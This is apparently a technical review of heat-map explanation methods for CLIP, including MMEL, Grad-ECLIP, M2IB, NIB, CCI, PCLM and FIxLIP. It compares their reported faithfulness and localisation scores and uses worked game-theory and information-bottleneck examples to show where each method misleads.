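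Imran and Lee call the transformation $T$ learned, but they also present MMEL as needing no training. They describe a grid search that tries combinations of values for the strength, temperature, layer weights and preservation factor. The two matrices in $T$ contain about 2.4 million numbers for vectors of length 768, far too many for a grid search, and they report no training data or objective for these matrices. If the matrices kept random starting values, $T$ would still map similar patches to similar vectors, so the relation term would mostly reflect similarities already present in CLIP.

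Imran and Lee criticise Grad-ECLIP for treating all layers equally and propose learnable layer weights instead, but the weights they report are 1.0 for all twelve layers. The criticism also does not apply to Grad-ECLIP's image map, which uses only the last layer because adding earlier ones made the results worse.

### Results on ImageNet and COCO

The paper appears to have no later version, and MMEL appears not to have been tested independently, so the only evidence is from the original experiments. The table shows deletion and insertion scores on ImageNet, measured by how often CLIP's first choice of class was right. The caption was either the correct class or the class CLIP predicted.

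| Measure | Caption | CLIP Surgery | Grad-ECLIP | MMEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion (lower is better) | Correct class | 0.3115 | 0.2464 | 0.2346 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | Predicted class | 0.3217 | 0.2543 | 0.2534 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | Correct class | 0.3832 | 0.3838 | 0.3825 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | Predicted class | 0.3727 | 0.3672 | 0.3527 |
| Insertion minus deletion | Correct class | 0.0717 | 0.1374 | 0.1479 |
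| Insertion minus deletion | Predicted class | 0.0510 | 0.1129 | 0.0993 |

With the correct class as the caption, MMEL's deletion score is 4.8% lower than Grad-ECLIP's, a modest improvement, and its insertion score is almost the same. With the predicted class, MMEL's deletion score is almost the same and its insertion score is 3.9% worse, so Grad-ECLIP does better. The second comparison matters more for understanding why CLIP chose a class.

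In their text, Imran and Lee report much larger gains over Grad-ECLIP, with a deletion score 17.2% lower and an insertion score 21.5% higher. No pair of figures in their tables gives either percentage. Even against the weaker version of Grad-ECLIP, which lacks the spatial weight, the largest differences are 16.4% for deletion and 15.4% for insertion, both for word importance on COCO. Against full Grad-ECLIP, all four COCO word scores differ by less than 1%. These small differences are unsurprising because MMEL's relation module works on a grid of image patches, and Imran and Lee do not explain how it would apply to words.

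The ImageNet scores have no measure of uncertainty. Zhao and colleagues tested their own insertion lead over CLIP Surgery, which was also about 0.001, by comparing the two curves step by step, and could not distinguish it from chance (p = 0.374). Imran and Lee also chose their settings by explanation-quality scores on "validation data", then reported results on the ImageNet validation set. They do not say whether the two sets were separate. If they overlapped, choosing settings this way could have produced a small gain by itself.

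On web photographs, MMEL did slightly better than M2IB on confidence drop (0.92 against 1.11) and confidence increase (42.1% against 41.6%). Brighter secondary areas could explain this, because neither measure corrects for how much of the picture stays visible. The comparison leaves out Grad-ECLIP, even though MMEL extends it.

MMEL's confidence increase for captions was 36.7%. Imran and Lee describe this as close to leading methods such as Kernel SHAP, which scored 46.9%. They list M2IB at 35.9%, just below MMEL, but the figure published with M2IB was 38.6%, which would put M2IB ahead.

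It is also unclear which model produced the results. Imran and Lee name ViT-B/32, a version of CLIP with 32-pixel patches, which splits a 224-by-224-pixel image into 49 patches and so has 50 tokens, including the class token. But their formulas have 197 tokens, which fits 16-pixel patches. The ImageNet figures for the older methods match published results for the 16-pixel model, while the confidence figures match those for the 32-pixel model. If MMEL ran on a single model throughout, one of the two tables compares methods on different models. The ImageNet gain is small enough that such a mismatch could account for all of it.

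Imran and Lee claim enhanced localisation in their title, but they report no pointing game, relevance mass or IoU results. Zhao and colleagues had already reported all three for Grad-ECLIP on ImageNet-S, so a direct comparison was possible. Imran and Lee also mention an evaluation on medical images but give no results for it. In their reference list, they attribute Grad-ECLIP to a paper on "medical transformer networks" and list incorrect co-authors. The method comes from Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Visual Explanation for Transformer-based CLIP*.

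The evidence for secondary objects and relations consists of example pictures. In one, the MMEL map covers a dog and a car for a caption that contains "behind". In another, it covers a dog, the inside of a car and traffic lights. Imran and Lee acknowledge that the maps can give too little weight to subtle features in scenes with more than ten objects, where there would be the most secondary objects.

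They also scrambled CLIP's weights layer by layer and found that the maps deteriorated. This result is reassuring about the gradient map but reveals little about the relation term, because the product of the two would change even if the relation term were the same everywhere.

### When the missing object was not evidence

A map that shows only the dominant object may accurately reflect what the model used. *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026) presents examples in which a plane, a motorcycle or a bus dominates the photograph and the text is "person". CLIP's heat maps barely marked the person and highlighted odd positions elsewhere. In another picture, the map for "cat" also covered a dog. The paper suggests that CLIP starts from the most conspicuous object and encodes the surroundings together with it. If so, brightening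 the person would make the map more plausible while hiding a real weakness of the model. But these examples are themselves heat maps, so they can't establish what CLIP used.

The gradient map that MMEL multiplies may also misrepresent CLIP, because Grad-ECLIP uses a single attention head in the last image layer. Cui and Fan (2026), in *Debunking Grad-ECLIP*, measured how this change to CLIP affects the matching score for two photographs and their captions. The original CLIP scored the matching pairs 29.1 and 35.1 and the mismatched pairs 16.3 and 14.1. The altered model scored the matching pairs 17.6 and 17.5 and the mismatched pairs 22.5 and 15.7, so it gave its highest score to a wrong caption. The sample is small, but the change is large. MMEL has the same problem unless it restores the original heads, and Imran and Lee do not mention doing so.

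*Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) uses patch similarity without a gradient map. It groups patches with similar vectors, then stops CLIP from attending to one group at a time, in every layer. The fall in the matching score becomes that group's value in the heat map. A secondary object that Grad-ECLIP leaves at zero can still receive a high value if blocking it lowers the score.

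With the correct class as the caption, this method had a deletion score of 0.181 and an insertion score of 0.418 on ImageNet, both clearly better than MMEL's. Both papers report the same scores for the older methods. The deletion test may favor this method because both measure the effect of removing image regions. All patches in a group share one value, so the method can't distinguish between two dogs in the same group. It also blocks only one group at a time, so it measures what the dog and the car each contribute but not what they contribute together.

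Khan and Lee's separate word maps also keep a small object from competing with a larger one. In their examples, the words "left" and "right" produced different maps, and the nouns still marked the same objects when the caption was reversed. This helps locate the objects, but it also means the noun maps do not show which relation the caption describes. Khan and Lee did not measure the accuracy of the maps for relation words.

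### A test for secondary objects and relations

A proper test of MMEL's aim would use photographs with captions that name two objects and a relation, and a separate annotated region for each object. Researchers could then compute the relevance mass in each region and compare it with the mass an even map would place there. A map that covers only the car would score well on the car and poorly on the dog, but combining the two regions would hide this failure.

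They would also need captions that are wrong in one respect. If the caption changes from "a dog behind a car" to "a dog behind a bicycle", the car should lose most of its brightness. If it changes instead to "a car behind a dog", both objects should stay bright, so overlap with the two regions cannot test the relation. Testing the relation would require annotations that mark the part of the image that shows which object is in front, such as the edge where the car hides part of the dog.

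Before looking for the evidence for a relation, researchers should check that CLIP responds to it. *Flow-CLIP* (2026) compares CLIP's scores for a correct caption and a similar wrong one. In a selected set of examples where the wrong caption swaps the colours of two objects, CLIP scored the wrong caption higher every time. In another example, it gave the higher score to a description that treats a racket as clothing. For pairs like these, a map that appears to show the correct relation would be misleading. The test of relations should therefore use only pairs for which CLIP scores the correct caption higher. It should then cover each object in the image separately, then both together, and measure the change in score.

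Imran and Lee don't report an ablation, which would remove one component at a time to show where any improvement comes from. The most informative runs would separately drop the relation term from their modified gradient map, use one copy of the patch vectors instead of three, and use the original query vectors without the two-layer network. Another run with random multipliers between 1 and 3 would show how much of the 0.012 improvement in deletion depends on relations between patches.

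## Locating evidence by withholding information

If a part of an image is evidence for a caption, removing it should weaken the match. The deletion test uses this idea to grade a finished heat map. Other methods use the same idea to make the map, by withholding part of what CLIP's image encoder has computed and measuring how the matching score changes. Some add noise to the features and search for the least information that preserves the match. Others hide whole groups of patches, one group at a time.

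### Mutual information and the bottleneck

Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

$H(X)$ is the uncertainty about $X$ in bits, and $H(X \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty that remains after learning $Y$. If photographs show a dog or a cat equally often, the uncertainty about the animal is 1 bit. A caption that always names the right animal removes all of it, so the mutual information is 1 bit. A caption that is right 90% of the time leaves 0.47 bits, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits. If the caption is unrelated to the animal, the mutual information is 0.

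M2IB, the method from *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution*, looks for a noisy version $Z$ of the image features that reveals as much as possible about the text and as little as possible about the image:

$$\max\; I(Z; E_T) - \beta\, I(Z; X)$$

Here $E_T$ is the text vector, $X$ is the image, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for keeping information. M2IB uses the text in place of the class label that earlier bottleneck methods needed. To explain the words, M2IB adds noise to the text features and uses the image vector as the target.

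The noise enters at one layer of the encoder. For each feature $f_i$, M2IB chooses a mask value $\lambda_i$ between 0 and 1 and computes

$$Z_i = \lambda_i f_i + \sigma(1-\lambda_i)\,\varepsilon_i$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is random noise and $\sigma$ sets its size. At $\lambda_i = 1$ the feature passes unchanged, and at $\lambda_i = 0$ only noise remains.

Neither mutual information term is practical to compute, so Wang and colleagues replace both with bounds. The first becomes the cosine matching score. The second becomes the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the probability distribution of the masked features is from that of pure noise. Mutual information describes a whole collection of image-text pairs, but M2IB fits a new mask for each pair. In practice, it finds the noisiest features that still match that pair's text.

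The heat map shows how much information survives at each position. For one feature with $\sigma = 1$, the divergence is

$$KL_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\lambda_i^2 f_i^2 + (1-\lambda_i)^2 - 1 - \ln(1-\lambda_i)^2\right]$$

For $f_i = 1$, this gives 0 at $\lambda_i = 0$, 0.44 at 0.5 and 2.21 at 0.9. A patch's brightness is the sum of these values over all its features, and the same sum for a text token gives the importance of a word or part of a word. Brightness also depends on the size of the features. With $\lambda_i = 0.5$, a feature of 2 scores 0.82, almost twice the score of a feature of 1.

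For web photographs, Wang and colleagues add the noise at layer 9 of 12, where patch tokens have already exchanged information. Noise at one position therefore removes all the information in that token, including information from elsewhere in the image.

### M2IB in different tests

In the Grad-ECLIP paper, Zhao and colleagues report that M2IB passed the pointing game on ImageNet-S in 26.4% of cases, compared with 89.0% for Grad-ECLIP. Wang and colleagues published the M2IB paper before Grad-ECLIP appeared, but both papers tested the relevance method of Chefer and colleagues. The first three rows of the table come from the M2IB paper and the rest from the Grad-ECLIP paper.

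| Test | M2IB | Chefer and colleagues | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence drop, web photographs | 1.11 | 1.63 | M2IB |
| Retraining, web photographs | 10.6% | 7.7% | M2IB |
| IoU, chest X-rays | 22.6% | 21.7% | M2IB |
| Pointing game, ImageNet-S | 0.264 | 0.471 | Chefer |
| Relevance mass, ImageNet-S | 0.356 | 0.444 | Chefer |
| Mask IoU, ImageNet-S | 0.147 | 0.089 | M2IB |
| Deletion, ImageNet (lower is better) | 0.363 | 0.336 | Chefer |
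| Insertion, ImageNet | 0.335 | 0.361 | Chefer |

The two papers agree on IoU, although M2IB's lead on X-rays is under one percentage point. The pointing game results are consistent with both IoU results, since a map can cover a fair share of an object and still have its highest value outside it. The faithfulness tests conflict, with M2IB doing better on retraining and the older method doing better on deletion and insertion.

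The settings may explain part of this. Wang and colleagues tuned M2IB on a CLIP model with 49 patches per image, while Zhao and colleagues tested one with 196. Settings chosen for the first model may work poorly on the second.

A third comparison gives yet another ranking. On photographs from RefCOCO, a dataset of described objects, Huang and colleagues report an IoU of 14.2% for M2IB and 13.5% for Grad-ECLIP, whereas on ImageNet-S Grad-ECLIP's IoU was about twice M2IB's. The RefCOCO gap is smaller than the standard deviation across runs, which was over two points for both methods, so it is weak evidence that M2IB is better. But it suggests that Grad-ECLIP's large lead on ImageNet-S does not carry over to every dataset.

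### Sensitivity to settings

M2IB's user must choose the noise level, the layer and $\beta$. Wang and colleagues tried 27 combinations on 500 web photographs, and the retraining score ranged from 5.6% to 12.7%. Nine of the combinations scored below the 7.7% that Chefer and colleagues' method reached in the main test, though that test used different photographs. For X-rays the range was 25.2% to 37.2%. Wang and colleagues kept the tuning pairs separate from the test pairs, so the reported results do not simply come from choosing the settings that scored best on the test pairs.

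The *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability* paper proposes a method, NIB, that needs neither $\beta$ nor noise. It multiplies all features $z$ of a layer by the same number $\lambda$, raises $\lambda$ from 0 to 1, and adds up each patch's contribution to the change in the matching score $S$:

$$A_i = \sum_c \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S(\lambda z)}{\partial (\lambda z_{ic})}\, z_{ic}\, d\lambda$$

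The index $c$ runs over the channels of patch $i$. The values add up to the difference between the score with all features present and the score with all features at zero. A value can be negative, which means the patch counts against the match. M2IB's divergences cannot show this. In one example, M2IB's map for a dog also marks a cat's face, which the NIB map leaves out.

This calculation is integrated gradients applied to a hidden layer. NIB's connection with information is weaker than its name suggests. Without noise, halving every feature loses no information, because doubling them restores the originals. The mutual information therefore stays the same until $\lambda$ reaches zero. Zhu and colleagues also use the matching score in place of mutual information with the text, so NIB distributes a change in score rather than an amount of information.

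Their experiments show a clear gain for words, but not for images. The table gives the confidence drop, where lower is better. The first row is the M2IB result in their main comparison, and the second is from their test of smaller $\beta$ values.

| Method | Image: web | Image: ImageNet | Image: Flickr8k | Words: web | Words: ImageNet | Words: Flickr8k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2IB, main comparison | 1.12 | 1.16 | 1.47 | 1.71 | 2.60 | 2.08 |
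| M2IB, $\beta = 0.01$ | 0.87 | 0.84 | 1.25 | 0.98 | 1.19 | 1.18 |
| NIB | 0.94 | 0.90 | 1.45 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.46 |

With $\beta = 0.01$, M2IB has a lower image drop than NIB on all three datasets. But a smaller $\beta$ highlights more of the image, and the confidence drop favors maps that keep more of it visible, so the lower drop does not show that M2IB's maps are better. For the same reason, the confidence drop is a poor guide for choosing $\beta$. The word results are more robust because the word test always keeps half of the words.

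NIB still has settings to choose, including the layer and the number of steps. On ImageNet, moving from layer 9 to layer 3 improved the image drop from 0.90 to 0.69 but worsened the word drop from 0.42 to 2.37. On web captions, going from 5 to 20 steps raised the word drop from 0.21 to 0.47, even though more steps should make the integral more accurate. The attribution that the theory defines may therefore score worse than a rough approximation of it.

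M2IB produces a map even for a caption unrelated to the image, because it keeps whatever raises the score. Huang and colleagues call these maps forced explanations. Their method, TIB, predicts how unreliable each image-caption pair is and reduces the pressure to fit the text accordingly. On RefCOCO, TIB had an IoU of 16.3% with correct captions, against 14.2% for M2IB, and 11.8% with altered captions, against 8.7%. But CLIP also gives mismatched pairs a score, and some part of the image may have raised it. If TIB darkens the map for such a pair, the map shows that the caption fits badly but no longer shows what produced the score.

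### Hiding groups of patches

The method that Agarwal and colleagues introduced in *Concept Regions Matter*, cluster-based concept importance (CCI), withholds image regions without adding noise. It blocks CLIP's attention to one group of similar patches at a time, in every layer. K-means clustering, which sorts feature vectors into a fixed number of groups, forms the groups, and the published examples use seven. If $s$ is the original matching score and $s_k$ the score with group $k$ hidden, every patch in the group gets the weight

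$$w_k = \frac{s - s_k}{\sum_j (s - s_j)}$$

Blocking attention avoids the grey squares and hard edges of pixel masking. It also stops information in the hidden patches from spreading in early layers, which noise added at layer 9 cannot do.

Dividing by the sum of the falls reverses the order of the groups when that sum is negative. If hiding three groups changes the score by -0.03, +0.02 and +0.02, the falls are 0.03, -0.02 and -0.02, which add up to -0.01. The weights become -3, 2 and 2, so the only group that supported the match gets the lowest weight. Dividing by the sum of the absolute values would prevent this.

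On COCO image retrieval, where CLIP must rank the right photograph among its top five, CCI had a lower deletion score than Grad-ECLIP (0.106 against 0.267) and a higher insertion score (0.351 against 0.320). On ImageNet, with the predicted class as the caption, CCI again had a lower deletion score (0.179 against 0.254) and a higher insertion score (0.389 against 0.367). The gains are larger on deletion, where removing a whole group of similar patches can erase an object almost completely.

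### Errors that come from the background

Agarwal and colleagues used CCI to estimate how often the background causes CLIP's mistakes. For each misclassified photograph, they made a map for the class CLIP had wrongly predicted. They then compared how much the map overlapped the foreground and the background, using outlines of both from another model. They attributed 9.1% of errors to the background on ImageNet and 6.7% on CounterAnimals, a set of animal photographs in usual and unusual surroundings. Confusion between similar classes, such as chimpanzee and siamang, accounted for 46.6% of errors on ImageNet and 60.4% on CounterAnimals.

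Correct answers can also rely on the background. CLIP recognised a water ouzel, a bird that lives by streams, but the CCI map highlighted the water. Counting errors alone therefore misses some cases where a model relies on the background, as it would for the classifier that used the sea to recognise boats.

The COVAR dataset tests CLIP's reliance on backgrounds more directly. For 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes, an image-editing model placed the object in 20 settings, including a beach, a kitchen and a railway track. CLIP's accuracy fell by an average of 23.8 percentage points, and by more than 50 for some classes. It often classified objects on railway tracks as locomotives or bullet trains. This is stronger evidence than the heat maps because the background itself changed, though the editing may also have introduced flaws that made the objects harder to recognise.

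On COVAR, CCI attributed 15.6% of errors to the background. This share rose to 33.9% when the object was also made smaller within the picture. Part of that rise could come from the measure. Suppose the object fills three of 196 patches and CCI puts it in a group of 28 patches. If only that group is bright, the map's IoU is 3/28 (0.11) with the object and 25/196 (0.13) with the background, so the rule would call this a background error even if CLIP had used only the object.

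### Finding small targets

Small objects are difficult for CCI because its groups can be much larger than the object. PCLM, the method of Ye and colleagues that compares patches with example objects and their backgrounds, withholds nothing. Its user supplies five photographs of a class with the object outlined in each. The average patch features on and around the objects form a foreground prototype $\mu_{fg}$ and a background prototype $\mu_{bg}$, and each patch $z$ of a new photograph gets the score

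$$s(z) = z^{T}\mu_{fg} - z^{T}\mu_{bg}$$

PCLM computes these scores in its nine enlarged windows and averages them where the windows overlap.

The table shows average precision on targets that fill less than 5% of the image. The best rival in each column is an existing heat-map method that received the class name and used the same nine windows.

| | VOC | COCO | ADE20K | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
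| PCLM | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.97 |
| Best rival | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.86 |
| PCLM without the background prototype | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.85 |

Subtracting the background matters most, since without it PCLM does worse than the best competing method in every case. But the competing methods had no outlined examples, so PCLM's lead partly reflects this extra information. Magnification can also make results worse. In one photograph, it moved the highlight from a chair at the edge to a person's head and clothing, and average precision fell from 0.59 to 0.01.

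CCI scored only 0.12 on the small VOC targets, but this was not a fair test. Ye and colleagues blocked attention only in the last layer, whereas the original method blocks it in every layer.

PCLM locates an object rather than explaining a prediction. It uses neither a caption nor a matching score, and it assumes that the object is present. Even if CLIP recognises a boat from the water around it, PCLM should highlight the hull, because the outlined examples define the boat as the target. Comparing PCLM's map with an explanation could show whether any of CLIP's evidence lies on the object.

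### Cost and detail

| Method | Model runs per image | Smallest unit of the map |
|---|---|---|
| M2IB | 100 forward runs, plus gradients | one patch |
| NIB | 12 forward and 10 backward | one patch |
| CCI with seven groups | 8 forward | a group of similar patches |
| PCLM | 9 forward, on enlarged windows | a quarter of a patch |

M2IB needs many runs because each of its ten steps uses ten copies of the image. Zhao and colleagues measured 0.58 seconds per image for M2IB and 0.017 seconds for Grad-ECLIP. Zhu and colleagues found that NIB was 2.4 to 3.1 times as fast as M2IB on their hardware. CCI needs few runs only when it has few groups, since hiding each of 196 patches separately would take 197 runs.

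### When either region is enough

Suppose CLIP can match a photograph with "boat" from either the hull or the water, and the sky helps slightly. Let $h$, $w$ and $k$ be the shares of the hull, water and sky features that remain, each between 0 and 1, and let the matching score be

$$S = 0.17 + 0.12\,\min(1,\, h+w) + 0.01\,k$$

| Hidden region | Score | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | |
| Hull | 0.30 | 0 |
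| Water | 0.30 | 0 |
| Sky | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| Hull and water | 0.18 | 0.12 |

If the three regions are separate groups, CCI measures a fall in the score of 0 for the hull, 0 for the water and 0.01 for the sky. Dividing each fall by their sum gives the sky a weight of 1 and the other two a weight of 0. The map therefore highlights the least important region and leaves the real evidence dark. A gradient taken at the intact image has the same problem, because a small change to the hull or the water leaves the score at 0.30.

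M2IB would keep either the hull or the water, but not both. Suppose, for simplicity, that it keeps or discards whole regions, and the information penalty is 0.01 for the hull and 0.03 each for the larger areas of water and sky. Keeping only the hull gives 0.29 - 0.01 = 0.28. Keeping only the water gives 0.26, and keeping both gives 0.25. M2IB therefore highlights the hull, which preserves the match with the smallest penalty.

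Changing $\beta$ changes the map but never adds the water. When $\beta$ is a tenth as large, the sky contributes enough to be kept, but the water still adds nothing beyond what the hull provides. When $\beta$ is fifteen times as large, the penalty for keeping even the hull exceeds its contribution, so the map highlights nothing.

This may also explain why M2IB's real maps sometimes mark only part of a sea or a bridge. Wang and colleagues noticed this and suggested that CLIP relies on only a few patterns there. But a bottleneck would also leave out the rest of the bridge if CLIP used all of it and any one part was enough on its own.

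NIB raises all features together. The score climbs until the hull and the water are both at half strength, and after that only the sky adds to it. NIB credits the hull and the water with 0.06 each and the sky with 0.01, which adds up to the full rise of 0.13. This is the most informative of the three maps, but it would look the same if the hull and the water each contributed 0.06 independently and CLIP needed both for the full score.

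The survey *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026) draws a similar distinction between modalities. Bottleneck methods measure how much information reaches the output, while other methods separate information that both modalities carry from information that only one carries or that emerges from the two together. For image regions, the simplest way to detect such an overlap is to hide them in pairs. Seven groups form 21 pairs, which is practical to test, but 196 single patches form 19,110. Larger groups leave fewer pairs to test and can also put interchangeable parts together. Two similar dogs will often share a group, so CCI hides both at once and the score falls, but a hull and the water around it look too different to be grouped together.

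## Attributing a match to pairs of words and image regions

A heat map gives each patch one value for the whole caption. If the caption is "a dog and a cat" and both animals are bright, the map doesn't show whether CLIP matched each animal with its own word or matched the dog with "cat" and the cat with "dog". Some methods therefore attribute the matching score to pairs of tokens, such as a word and a patch. Most of them use ideas from cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide a group's joint result among its members.

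### A game with two animals and two words

A simple example is a game with four players: a dog patch, a cat patch, and the words "dog" and "cat". The score $v(S)$ is the match when only the players in the set $S$ are visible. It rises by 1 when the dog patch and "dog" are both visible, and by another 1 when the cat patch and "cat" are both visible, so the full score is 2.

A player's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders in which the $n$ players could join:

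$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\left[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\right]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all players. The dog patch contributes 1 if "dog" has already joined and 0 otherwise. Since "dog" joins before the patch in half of all orders, the dog patch has a Shapley value of 0.5, and so do the other three players. The Banzhaf value gives every set $S$ the same weight, $1/2^{n-1}$, and is also 0.5 for each player here. If CLIP had matched the wrong pairs, all these values would still be 0.5.

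The interaction between two players measures what they add together beyond their separate contributions:

$$\Delta_{ij}(S) = v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S)$$

$\Delta_{ij}(S)$ is 1 for the dog patch and "dog", whichever other players are visible, and always 0 for the dog patch and "cat". With the other two players visible, for example, the value for the dog patch and "cat" is 2 - 1 - 1 + 0 = 0. Shapley and Banzhaf interactions average $\Delta_{ij}(S)$ over the sets $S$ with different weights, but they give the same values in this game.

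| | Interaction with "dog" | Interaction with "cat" | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog patch | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Cat patch | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Single values can also fail to show any of the evidence. If each wrong pair subtracted 1 from the score, every Shapley value would be 0, and the heat map would be blank even though the model distinguishes the two animals perfectly.

### FIxLIP

*Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* turns a real image-text pair into such a game, with every patch and every text token as a player. Its method, FIxLIP, hides a patch by giving it a uniform average colour and hides a text token by stopping the text encoder from attending to it. The score $v(M)$ is CLIP's matching score when only the tokens in the mask $M$ are visible. FIxLIP approximates it with a simple additive model:

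$$\hat{v}(M) = e_0 + \sum_{i \in M} e_i + \sum_{\{i,j\} \subseteq M} e_{\{i,j\}}$$

The constant $e_0$ is the score with everything hidden, $e_i$ is the effect of one token, and $e_{\{i,j\}}$ is the effect of a pair. A pair can be a word and a patch, two words, or two patches. In the animal game, this model fits exactly, with a coefficient of 1 for each correct pair and 0 for all other terms.

No such model fits every mask of a real CLIP input, so FIxLIP chooses the values that minimise a weighted squared error, which the paper calls *p*-faithfulness:

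$$F_p = \sum_{M \subseteq N} p^{|M|}(1-p)^{n-|M|}\left(v(M) - \hat{v}(M)\right)^2$$

This is the average error when each token stays visible with probability $p$, independently of the others. The pair values that minimise it are weighted Banzhaf interactions:

$$e_{\{i,j\}} = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} p^{|S|}(1-p)^{n-2-|S|}\,\Delta_{ij}(S)$$

With $p = 0.5$, every mask has equal weight and the result is the ordinary Banzhaf interaction. For an input of 226 tokens, the average mask hides 113 of them. With $p = 0.7$ it hides about 68, which keeps the input closer to a normal photograph and caption and partly addresses the objection that masked inputs are unnatural. Still, nearly all masks hide between 20% and 40% of the tokens, so the complete image-text pair, whose score the method is supposed to explain, has almost no influence on the fit.

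### From pairs back to a heat map

The pair values convert into one value per token:

$$h_i = e_i + p\sum_{j \neq i} e_{\{i,j\}}$$

These are the weighted Banzhaf values of the fitted model, and they can be drawn as an ordinary heat map. Unlike Shapley values, they need not add up to the difference between the full and the empty score. In the animal game, each player gets $p$, so the four values add up to the score of 2 at $p = 0.5$ but to 2.8 at $p = 0.7$.

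The choice of $p$ matters more when two regions can replace each other, as in the earlier boat example, where either the hull or the water was enough for the match. With the caption fixed, the hull and the water each have an individual effect of 0.12, and the pair has an effect of -0.12. The negative pair value shows the overlap, which ordinary heat maps could not. After conversion, each region gets $0.12(1-p)$, which is 0.06 at $p = 0.5$, 0.036 at $p = 0.7$ and 0.012 at $p = 0.9$, barely above the sky's 0.01. A higher $p$ therefore keeps the images more natural but lowers the score of any evidence that has a substitute.

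Users can also keep only the pairs that include one chosen word, which gives a map for that word within the full caption. In one example from the FIxLIP paper, the strongest interaction linked the token "doll" to a patch showing the printed word "dollar". A person asked to point to the doll would not mark that patch, so the pair values exposed implausible evidence here.

However, a token may be only part of a word. In another example, the most important token was "ant", and CLIP can split "hydrant" into "hydr" and "ant". *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (2026) applies FIxLIP to a medical dual encoder and adds a grammatical parse of the text, which provides units larger than word pieces.

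### The cost of pairs

With 196 image patches and 30 text tokens, a CLIP model has 226 players and therefore 226 × 225 / 2 = 25,425 pairs. Estimating a value for every pair takes a very large number of scores. FIxLIP obtains these scores with relatively few encoder runs because a dual encoder processes image and text separately. The method encodes $m$ masked images and $m$ masked texts, then compares every image vector with every text vector. This takes $2m$ encoder runs and gives $m^2$ scores, so 1,000 masks of each kind give a million scores.

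These scores are not independent, since each masked image appears in 1,000 of them. The FIxLIP paper proves that the estimate of the error is still correct on average, but in the worst case its variance is of the same order as with only about $m$ independent scores. The shortcut made the model runs more than 20 times faster and the whole procedure about five times faster. It would not work for a model in which words and patches attend to each other, because every combination would need its own run.

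For larger models, FIxLIP also reduces the number of pairs. It can keep only the 5,880 pairs of a word and a patch, or only the 72 tokens with the largest individual attributions, which leaves 2,556 pairs. The second option can discard important evidence. In the version of the animal game where wrong pairs subtract 1, every token has an attribution of 0, so this filter could drop any of them.

Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, reduce the number of scores instead. They fit decision trees to a sample of masks and their scores, then calculate the trees' interactions exactly. One of their explanations of SigLIP-2, a newer dual encoder, used 2,048 model calls, whereas the FIxLIP experiments used about two million scores per pair. The trees may not match the model perfectly. Estimating the interactions in the remaining error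 can correct for this, but Thies and colleagues advise against it for inputs with 30 or more tokens unless the sample is very large.

### Four pictures in one image

The FIxLIP paper tests whether an explanation links each word to the right object. Every test image combines four ImageNet photographs, such as a banana, a cat, a tractor and a ball, and the text names one, two, three or all four of them. An interaction is correct if it is positive between a word and its own photograph or negative between a word and another photograph. The score is the share of the total absolute interaction value that comes from correct interactions. The table gives average scores for a CLIP model with 16-pixel patches, arranged in columns by the number of objects named in the text.

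| Method | 1 named | 2 named | 3 named | 4 named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Shapley values | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| FIxLIP, Shapley interactions | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| FIxLIP, $p = 0.5$ | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Moeller and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

As the text names more objects, the score for Shapley values falls from 0.66 to 0.42, while FIxLIP with Shapley interactions stays between 0.76 and 0.79. Most of the fall comes from the test's design. If the same map, without negative values, is used for every named word, a bright patch can be correct for only one of them. With $k$ named objects, even a perfect map of this kind scores $1/k$, which is 1, 0.50, 0.33 and 0.25 across the columns. Grad-ECLIP's scores are close to this limit from the second column on. The test thus shows that one value per patch cannot express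 which word matches which region, but it provides little information about how well Grad-ECLIP locates the named objects as a group.

The paper also gives 0.25 as the score of a random explanation. This is correct if all values are positive, but values with random signs would score about 0.5. FIxLIP scores well above both figures, but its advantage over a random explanation is smaller than the paper's baseline suggests.

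On the same test with 16-pixel patches, FIxLIP scored 0.86 to 0.88 for SigLIP-2 and 0.81 to 0.82 for CLIP. With 32-pixel patches, it scored 0.89 to 0.90 for SigLIP-2 and 0.81 to 0.85 for CLIP. The paper concludes that interactions explain SigLIP-2 more faithfully. But the scores would also rise if SigLIP-2 distinguished the four pictures better, and the test cannot separate these two causes. The images used for the two models may also differ. SigLIP's tokenizer splits "goldfish" and "ipod", so the researchers left out texts with those words for the SigLIP models, which removed seven of the ten combinations in which the text names all four objects.

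### Deleting words and patches together

The insertion and deletion tests for FIxLIP used 1,000 COCO image-caption pairs with high matching scores and removed words and image patches together. An ordinary heat map ranks the tokens once, but when pairs of tokens also have values, the best set of ten tokens may not contain the best set of nine. FIxLIP therefore searches for a new set at every size. The search is greedy, adding one token at a time, because trying every set would take too long.

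FIxLIP separated the insertion and deletion curves more widely than Grad-ECLIP and the method of Moeller and colleagues. It could also find tokens whose removal raised the score. As expected, $p = 0.7$ worked best when up to half of the input was missing and $p = 0.3$ when more was missing. FIxLIP performed worse on models with more patches.

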